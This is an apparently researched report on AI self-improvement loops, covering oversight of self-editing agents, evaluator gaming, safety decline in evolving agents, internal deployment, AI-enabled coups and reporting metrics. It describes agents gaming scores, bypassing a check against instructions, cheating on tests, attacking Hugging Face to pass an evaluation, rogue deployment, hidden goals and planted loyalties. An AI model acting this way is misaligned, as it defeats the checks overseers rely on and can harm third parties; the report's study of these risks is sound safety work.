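Another approach is to count what people discover instead of studying how they work. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this for METR in August 2026, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Anyone can inspect such records, unlike Anthropic's internal scores. But public records are less useful for judging the self-improvement loop inside a company, because they leave out better training algorithms that the company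 keeps secret. A rise in discoveries can also have other causes, such as more people searching or more of them publishing what they find.

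## Can people still check what a self-improving system changes?

OpenAI and Anthropic report that people still supervise their AI research. This supervision works only if people can tell what a change does, and self-improvement makes that harder in three ways. A system that searches for a high score may find one without doing what its designers wanted. It may produce changes faster than people can read them. And a model that helps build its successor may pass on its own flaws.

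### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model run commands and change files. The agent edits only this software. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

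The system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to create a new agent. Each new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which weed out agents that can no longer edit code. Those that remain attempt 50 more, and the most promising attempt 200 in total. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. On one benchmark, two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents.

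That benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible, such as a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file. They also seem to be real improvements, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot even though its run had not used that benchmark.

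Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with strict time limits and restricted network access. The archive logs each version's parent and what changed. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. The researchers monitored the code changes and found no harmful behaviour, but the system evaluated each change without human involvement.

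These safeguards contain the agents and make their changes traceable, but they can't ensure that the score measures the right thing. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in which the model claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't. They scored each new version from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this. One version made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had bypassed the check, against instructions, without fixing the fault. A search based on score alone would have ranked the second version higher. A reviewer can find the exact change responsible in the log, but only if someone doubts the perfect score enough to look.

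### Programs that game the evaluator

Systems that search for ordinary algorithms have the same problem. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents a system called Vesper. After Vesper's evaluator scores a program, another AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits a weakness in the scoring. Programs that fail this review can't be used as parents for new programs. Otherwise, one program with a score inflated by cheating could become the ancestor of most later programs.

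They tested Vesper on a geometry problem, which is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles can't overlap, so their total area can't exceed 1, and this limits the sum to

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

The best genuine solutions scored about 2.636. With the second check off, the stronger of the two models Ishibashi and colleagues used produced programs that scored above 10 billion.

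With the check on, the reviewing agent flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs, and 16.6% when that model could also look up records of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the smaller model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models game the evaluator more often, but they tested only two models on one problem, with two runs per setting. The reviewing agent may also have missed some programs that gamed the evaluator or wrongly flagged some that didn't.

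A score of 10 billion is easy to spot. Ishibashi and colleagues could discard every score above 3, and the best remaining result was as good as the best with the reviewing agent. But few problems in AI research have a known limit like this. If a new training method raises a test score by 3%, researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the model improved or the method exploited a weakness in the test.

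Agents that focus on a score can also do harm outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that OpenAI agents carried out over several days in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an article in the National Law Review, the agents were trying to pass a test they expected to fail, and OpenAI did not notice the attack until one of the targets began tracking it.

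### What the score leaves out

A system can also earn its score without cheating while getting worse at something nobody is measuring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this "misevolution" when it leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. The paper studies four parts of an agent that can change with experience: the model's parameters, its memory of past tasks, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

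To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and write down the lessons. To test workflow, they used a program that rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to make it better at coding. They gave each agent a standard set of 160 requests for malicious software before and after this process. As a simple fix, they then tried adding an instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules, or to consider safety when choosing between answers.

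| Part that evolved | Response to malicious requests | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refuses | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produces what was asked for | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refuses | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produces what was asked for | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result illustrates why reading a change may not be enough. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them into one answer, favouring the more detailed solutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar change to itself. The most detailed answer to a request for malicious software is often the most dangerous one, even though a preference for detail looks harmless.

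Shao and colleagues had no comparable earlier stage to measure for tools. Across eight models, agents built or reused their own tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents considered adopting software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time. Explicitly telling that model to check for safety raised its refusal rate to 69%.

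These were research systems without the safeguards of a commercial product, and the workflow agent was already producing most of the malicious output requested of it before it evolved. The agents were also improving at tasks whose scores did not include safety. The study is good evidence that safety can decline when nobody measures it, but it does not show that a decline is inevitable. Developers can add safety tests to the score, but these only help with dangers they have thought of.

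### More changes than people can read

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced fewer than six new versions a day, which a person could keep up with. Anthropic's engineers, by contrast, already produce code with Claude faster than they can review it, and research agents can be just as prolific. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models and proposed 1,601 methods. At an hour each, reading them all would take one person 40 working weeks.

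Having a person study every proposed method would also cost far more than producing the methods. In a typical search, five agents worked for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a method cost at most about $6.40, not counting the chips for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A company that required human review of every method would lose most of the savings from automating the research.

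People need to check only the winning proposal, so Google's engineers can ignore thousands of losing programs. This works well when the winner is as short as the data-centre scheduling rule, but less well when it is a long program like the German Aerospace Center's, which contained a formula that the team couldn't justify. The number of failures still matters, because the best of 150 noisy results is likely to look better than it really is.

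Plain-language descriptions can make reviewing faster. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model describe its strategy in words before it writes each program, because it isn't always obvious from code and scores alone when two programs use the same idea. The descriptions are intended to improve the search, but they could also help a reviewer.

A description helps only if it matches the code. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards. Another AI then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. This makes the human reviewer's job manageable, but the reviewer then relies on an AI to read the code properly.

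### Flaws that pass to the next model

If the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a bad change, someone can find it in the code and go back to an earlier version. A flaw that reaches a new model through its training is much harder to undo. For example, if a model writes training data for its successor, any flaw the successor learns is spread across its parameters, which nobody can read the way they read code. The National Law Review article cites one AI lab's warning that misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, could compound with each generation until humans lose control.

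The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues' tests of models that train themselves. In one method, a model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. Every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two models, measuring safety every ten steps, and saw it decline gradually over 200 steps.

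This could happen even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a person checking it for dangerous material could have found nothing wrong. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

However, most of these models were small, and each was updating itself rather than building a separate successor. Frontier developers also give new models far more safety training than Shao and colleagues gave theirs. The results make it plausible that a flaw could develop without anyone putting it there, but they don't show how often one would survive a company's full training and testing.

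A flaw would be especially hard to catch if it also affected the checking. Suppose the same model writes the training code, chooses the safety tests and reviews the results. If the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of deception, it may fail to prevent it, test for it or notice it in the results. Using a different model for each job would help, but less if the models had all learned from similar data.

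### What people and AI can still check

People can check some changes without understanding why they work. Engineers can run a new kernel and the old one on the same inputs, confirm that the results agree, and time both. Google checked AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule on matrix shapes that the search hadn't used. A faster kernel that passes such checks is safe to use even if nobody could have thought of it.

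Human approval is another safeguard as long as people supervise the work, as they still do at OpenAI and Anthropic. The National Law Review article recommends that companies require documented approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, which would give someone a clear chance to stop a bad change. But a reviewer would probably have approved Shao and colleagues' evolved workflow, because nothing in it looked dangerous.

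AI can do some of the checking as well. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help develop their successors could also help align them, which means making them behave as people intend. Chen and colleagues tested this idea in a study published that August, with encouraging results. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each behaviour, Claude agents searched the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open-weight model, and used the test scores to improve their next proposals.

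For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven behaviours for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the researchers had no chance to test and revise theirs.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released version. This is some evidence that a model can help align a stronger one, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the experiment covered only the ten behaviours.

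An AI monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three in its search, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its written reasoning. It adds that this may not be true of future models. The monitor and the agents were also all Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots.

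### When the effects appear late

Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many ideas because each training run took only about half an hour. But some failures may appear only occasionally, and only after a model has worked on its own for days. If a failure occurs in one task out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each task takes two days and testers can run 100 at a time, that takes 60 days. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

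Shao and colleagues saw a small example of a late failure when they simulated a customer-service agent that remembered how customers had rated it. The agent behaved consistently for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, which a test ending at round 50 would have missed.

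A safety method may also look successful when a person approves it but stop working later in the same model's training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their safety gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Finding the cause of an agent's misbehaviour afterwards is also slow. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs were responsible, but acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, a company that uses its models to build new ones may already have trained a successor with the faulty model.

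## What follows if only a few companies can run the loop?

The tests, logs and approvals that might catch a bad change are all inside the company that made it. How much this matters depends on how many companies can run the loop and how far one can get ahead of the rest. As of December 2026, only a handful can run it, and none has led the public rankings for long, though those rankings cover only released models.

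### What it takes

Anyone can download an open-source algorithm-discovery program and use it to find better algorithms, as the team at the German Aerospace Center did. But to run a feedback loop, the same company must have a model good enough to find improvements, the chips to test them, and a training process that applies them to the next version of that model. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a faster way to train Gemini can give Google's next search a better model to start from, while Klarna's faster training did not improve AlphaEvolve.

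Chips are probably the hardest of these to get. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by the four American companies that build the most data centres. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and most have raised their forecasts since January.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
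| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

This is far more than the four spend on AI research, because it also covers servers they rent to customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. High spending also doesn't guarantee a leading model. Amazon plans to spend the most, but in late October models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute, some of it from companies in the table. Google sells access to Claude, a competitor to Gemini, through its cloud.

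A developer with less money can still get close to the leading models. Mint says the Chinese company DeepSeek matched America's best models in early 2025 for a fraction of the cost. That may overstate DeepSeek's performance, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by at least four months since 2023, and by seven on average.

### Models that stay inside

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues found few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

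Delays like these may only reflect the time needed to test a model and prepare it for customers. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have stronger reasons to hold models back in the future. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour these companies employ, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to a company used internally than sold. Selling the model would also let competitors use it. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will release nothing before then.

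Most companies need customers and investors too much to keep their best models private. The researchers Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought the best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. The Indian Express reports that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic also involved unreleased models, so the gap still exists. A one-release lead matters more when each release is a bigger improvement.

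An AI company also has an advantage when it uses the same model as everyone else, because it has far more compute to run it. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says a company has "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. That is a loose guess, but even a tenth of it would let a company test ideas on a scale that no customer could.

### A six-month lead at twice the speed

Suppose two companies improve at the same pace and one of them is six months ahead. The leader's AI then doubles its pace, while the rival carries on as before. Every month, the leader makes two months' worth of progress at the old pace, so it gains a month on the rival. After t months,

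lead = 6 + t

measured in months of progress at the old pace. After a year, the lead has grown from six months to 18.

Suppose the efficiency of algorithms used to triple every year. The leader's algorithms are then about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's at the start (3^0.5) and 5.2 times as efficient a year later (3^1.5). By then, the rival would need 5.2 times as many chips as the leader to make up for the difference.

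Stix and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the yearly gain in efficiency rises from threefold to ninefold. This doubles the rate of progress, as in this example, although they call it a tripling. At the old pace, a ninefold gain would have taken two years (3 × 3 = 9), so what used to take a year now takes six months.

The rival would have trouble noticing how far behind it is. Suppose the leader releases each model six months after starting to use it. At the end of the year, the rival compares its best model with the leader's latest release and concludes that it is six months behind. It is actually 18 months behind, because the leader's unreleased model is ahead of that release by another 12 months of progress at the old pace. A regulator who tests only released models would make the same mistake.

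### Why the rival might keep up

In the example, the rival never speeds up its research, which is unlikely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use AI in their research already. If the rival doubles its pace six months after the leader did, it will be behind by 12 months of work at the old pace. It can now do that work in six months, so the lead is again six months of calendar time.

More generally, a rival with the same chips and methods follows the leader's path with a constant delay. How much the delay matters depends on r, the returns to research. In the earlier growth model, where AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 days, a rival 100 days behind starts with algorithms half as efficient as the leader's. By the leader's tenth doubling, the leader's algorithms are about six times as efficient as the rival's if r is 1.2, but only about 15% more efficient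 if r is 0.8. The advantage of being first therefore grows over time only if r is above the threshold at which the loop speeds up.

Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs, because they take with them a good sense of what worked and what didn't. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers away from other developers. Rivals may also find the same improvements themselves. Google's chip-design software independently found the saving that AlphaEvolve had made in a circuit, and rivals who search similar code with similar models should often duplicate each other's discoveries.

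Anthropic evidently thinks other companies could use its ideas, since Sam McCandlish feared that an unredacted METR report would give them a roadmap. A roadmap only helps companies that could follow it, so at least part of Anthropic's advantage must be knowledge rather than chips.

Automation could close one of these leaks, though. If AI agents make the important discoveries, fewer employees will know about them and be able to take them to a competitor when they change jobs.

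### What the rankings show

Leads among publicly released models have been getting shorter. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models have stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

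The gaps are small too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out, two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The frontier usually rises 14 points a year, so two points amount to about seven weeks of progress. By late October, Fable 5.1's score had also risen to 166, although the model was the same, so a gap of this size may be partly an artefact of measurement. On a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

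This is decent evidence that no company has pulled far ahead of the others so far, but weaker evidence about leads that matter for the loop. A company can hold back a better model until a rival launches one, so the top spot can change often whatever the size of the real gap. An overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is probably more useful for building AI.

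METR's finding doesn't seem to fit the rankings. If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October 2025 while its rivals kept to the old one, it would have gained about a year on them by October 2026, or around 14 points. But its best released model was only level with OpenAI's. Perhaps Anthropic started well behind, or METR's estimate is too high. OpenAI may also have sped up, though the 16.4 points a year it reports for its own models is far less than double the old pace. If none of these explains the gap, Anthropic has a real lead in models it has not released, which the rankings don't cover.

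### Unseen use inside a company

Stix and colleagues worry most about what happens before a model is released. Companies make their public models safe partly to satisfy customers and protect their reputations, and both incentives are weaker for a model that only employees use. Developers also experiment with versions that comply with every request, including harmful ones, and may let internal models access code, chips and training data that customers' models can't.

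They describe two ways this could go badly. In one, a model with goals of its own helps to build its successors while hiding those goals, and gradually gains control of more of the company's machines. In the other, the AI does what it is told, and the danger comes from the people instructing it. An intelligence explosion that came only from better software would need no new data centres or unusual chip purchases, so outsiders might get no warning of either danger. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system, so regulators can't see it before release, when its risks are least well understood.

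Stix and colleagues admitted that much of this was speculation in 2025, when they had no public evidence about how companies guarded their internal models. Some evidence is now available. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing. This supports the worry, although "plausibly" and "minimal" limit the claim considerably.

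### No longer needing anyone's cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how people might use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. If AI could do these jobs, a small group would no longer need others' cooperation.

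Stix and colleagues imagine how this could start inside an AI company where only an executive and a few trusted researchers have access to the next model. They may begin with harmless uses and drift into pursuing their own ends, with no subordinates who might object and leak. Anyone who controls the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, could add one line telling it to always act in their interest. Stix and colleagues mention a report, which an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed, that xAI's chatbot Grok 3 at one point had instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, so people outside xAI could at least notice strange answers.

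An insider could also tamper with the next model's training to make it secretly loyal to them. If each model helps train its successor, the loyalty might persist in later models, in which case the insider would have to succeed only once.

Present AI is a long way from replacing an army or a civil service. OpenAI's agents still can't finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The plotters would also have to be ahead of everyone who might resist them, which is difficult if another company is only seven weeks behind. But they might not need to be ahead of other AI companies, at least at first. If the government relies on released models, the gap that matters is between those models and the plotters' internal model, and a fast loop widens that gap even when all the companies are equally advanced.

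### Market power and haste

A less dramatic danger is that one company comes to dominate the economy. AI workers can work around the clock, and a company can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. According to Stix and colleagues, a few "superstar" firms could then outcompete businesses staffed by people in almost any industry they entered, and regulators and trade unions could not move fast enough to restrain them.

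In late 2026, AI companies still compete on price. Meta has released a model for routine tasks at ten cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and Anthropic says its small Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5. Sellers cut prices like this when customers can go elsewhere, so we can infer little from these cuts about what a company would charge if it were two years ahead of its rivals.

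Close competition also makes companies hurry. In 2025, Mint described developers as convinced that if they paused, others would press ahead, so they might as well continue. Elon Musk launched Grok only months after calling for a moratorium on such work. Self-improvement adds to the pressure, because whoever achieves it first expects to pull away. If a lead lasts seven weeks, a one-week safety review uses up a seventh of it. Transformer concluded that companies have major incentives to take humans out of the loop.

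Investors add pressure that could slow the loop or speed it up. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October, after announcing slower advertising growth and leaving its spending plans unchanged. A company in that position might slow the loop by buying fewer chips. Or it might try to get results sooner from the chips it has, and automating more of the research is an obvious way to do that. Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might delay going public to focus on safety, so he seems to see some conflict between the two.

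Reducing one of these dangers therefore tends to increase the other. Rivals only weeks apart keep each other from dominating a market or a state, but they have little time for caution. A company two years ahead has time to be careful, but it can also be careless without losing its lead.

### The case for few developers

Each additional company that can run the loop adds another chance of a serious accident. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of one per year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 19% with four companies and about 87% with 40. If an AI at one company escapes human control, the precautions taken by the other 39 may not matter much.

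A few companies are also easier to watch. METR could study internal models at four of them within a few months, and it is hard to see how a non-profit group could do the same for 40. A few companies can also agree more easily. After Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in September for slower progress, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed his essay, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports. And if only one company has a dangerous tool, it can keep that tool from most people. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and OpenAI offers it only to security customers it has approved. This restriction would do little good if dozens of companies had a similar model and one of them sold it to anybody.

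Profit sometimes gives companies a reason to make AI safer. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or lies about having finished a job. Companies also have some reason to prevent such behavior in their own research agents, because an agent that cheats on its tests wastes the company's computing time. But profit gives a company much less reason to prevent harms to people other than itself and its customers, or harms that appear only after it has beaten its competitors.

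This is a strong case that a few companies would be easier to supervise, but it doesn't show that anyone is actually supervising them. METR got access because the companies allowed it, and Anthropic decided which of its evidence the public could read. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new products in the first week of October despite endorsing Amodei's essay. Some critics called the understanding among the four companies a cartel, and they have a point, since companies that can easily agree to slow down can just as easily agree on something that benefits only themselves.

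### Would public control help?

If a government took over the leading developers, they would no longer face pressure from investors, and the people in charge would answer to voters, at least in a democracy. But Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns, including the undetected accumulation of power, would remain if companies merged with a government project or came under partial state control. The danger of a coup might even grow, because a government already commands an army and can classify information that a company could only keep confidential.

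National control would not end the race either, because states would then compete instead of companies. Mint argues that competitive pressure applies "even more strongly to governments", and quotes Donald Trump's vow to do "whatever it takes" for America to lead in AI.

A joint international project could end the race among its members and let each of them see what the others were doing. If the project excluded China, it would still have a competitor about seven months behind, going by Epoch AI's average, and could not pause for much longer than that without losing its lead. If China joined, America and China would each have to share their best algorithms with their main rival.

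Such a project would also put the frontier models and chips in one place, with no rival close enough to constrain it. How concentrated power became would then depend on who had to agree before the project acted. If training the next model required the consent of several governments, each with its own staff reading the logs, no small group could easily use the project for itself. Power over AI would be more concentrated than it is among today's companies if one director could give the order alone.

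## How could outsiders learn how fast the loop is running?

To judge how fast the loop is running, people need to know how much of a company's research is done by AI, how good its unreleased models are, and how much compute it gives its AI agents. Only the company has this information. Outsiders can test released models, but the company may already be using a better one. METR tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these skills were also getting harder to measure.

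Outsiders need companies to publish figures or let evaluators in, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. So far, they have depended almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

### Fourteen things to measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March. Some track how much of the research AI does and how quickly models improve. Others track what they call the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it if AI does some of the reviewing well. These eight metrics have the most direct bearing on the loop:

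| Metric | What it could reveal | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could take over more of the work | Companies and outside testers | Real research is messier than a test, and answers can leak into training data |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | Companies and outside researchers | People may have found the improvements without AI |
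| Staff surveys | Where AI helps, and whether safety teams gain as much as other teams | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design | People misjudge their own speed |
| Researchers' use of time | How much time people spend checking AI's work | Companies, with tracking software that outsiders build | Hours of checking may catch few mistakes |
| Defects in AI's work | How well human review works | Companies | The count includes only defects that someone found |
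| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight AI needs | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | A falling count may mean that AI hides its attempts better |
| How a company divides its compute | Whether AI agents are getting a larger share | Companies, with rough estimates by outsiders | Agents may use the compute for work of little value |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing people | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | The share also changes with chip prices and salaries |

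The last metric, for example, can easily rise without AI doing any more of the research. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on staff, so compute is 75% of the total. If higher chip prices raise the compute bill to $9 billion, the share rises to 82%.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together for this reason. It may be fine for AI to take part in more high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start, but it's a serious concern if the defect rate in AI's work is rising at the same time.

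Two other metrics come from experiments. In one, a company tells an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of its working environment, then counts how many attempts its monitoring catches. A high detection rate suggests the monitoring works, but it doesn't show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted. In the other, people, AI systems and mixed teams all attempt the same research tasks. If AI alone does as well as the mixed teams, people are no longer adding much. If the mixed teams do better, people may be catching AI's mistakes, or they may just be doing a separate part of the job. The experimenters can distinguish between these explanations only if they set the rules for working together in advance.

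One of the easiest metrics to start with is a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. If staff follow its rules, such a list would show outsiders more about the move from assisted to autonomous self-improvement than a count of lines of code would.

Companies would have to collect most of these figures themselves, and they are more likely to publish the flattering ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company speeding ahead of the others, which is what people most want to know about. If three companies progress at their old pace and a fourth at three times its old pace, the average is only 1.5 times the old pace.

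METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an outsider can collect many of these figures, such as headcounts and spending on AI agents. But the list of METR's material that thezvi quotes doesn't include how much time researchers spend checking AI's work or how many defects they miss. METR was studying speed, which is only half of what Chan and colleagues want to track.

### From voluntary figures to required ones

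In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, urged policymakers to consider requiring companies to submit standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The paper's 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Senior people at two of the companies that would have to report therefore support the idea, though that doesn't commit their employers to it.

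Some of the reports would help estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The most useful figure for this is the split of a company's research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for AI that does research. Researchers need it to estimate r, the returns to research. Whitfill and Wu lacked some of this data and had to make an assumption instead.

Other reports would help detect an explosion that had already begun. They would cover measures such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies would also describe how they decide to use an internal model more widely, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

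Reports would have to be frequent to be useful during an explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress. At ten times the current pace, a company that reported every three months would make two and a half years' worth of progress between reports.

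Chan, Winter and colleagues also describe two stronger measures that governments could consider requiring. Independent evaluators could test a model before the company starts using it internally, which would cover the period that tests at release miss. Or auditors could work inside the company to examine or supervise its research. Chan and colleagues compare this to how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at American nuclear plants and how the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks.

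The strictest rules would apply either to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or to any company whose models pass a fixed level of that ability. The choice matters more as the technology spreads. A rule for the frontier would always cover a few leaders, but it would miss a company that reached a dangerous level a year after them. A fixed level would cover that company and eventually perhaps dozens of others, and overseeing them all would require far more auditors than exist today.

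### Why METR rejected the February argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what an auditor can add. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's own studies had also found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

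Sample size matters even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job, and all 15 say no. Even if 18% of the company's researchers thought it could, there would be about a 5% chance of this result. Anthropic also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a no in its summary of the survey.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. A model that can't replace any researcher may still help all of them work much faster. METR later found that Anthropic's acceleration comes mostly from AI assisting people.

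Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key area of research. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

The absence of public reports is reasonable evidence about what Opus 4.6 could do, because anyone could use it. The same absence would be worthless as evidence about an internal model, because hardly anyone outside the company could have tested it. An auditor there needs access to the company's own records.

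METR also wrote a second version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it still found the conclusion inadequately supported. The review seems to have improved the report without fixing it, and METR had no power to require further changes.

### Low risk, but perhaps past the threshold

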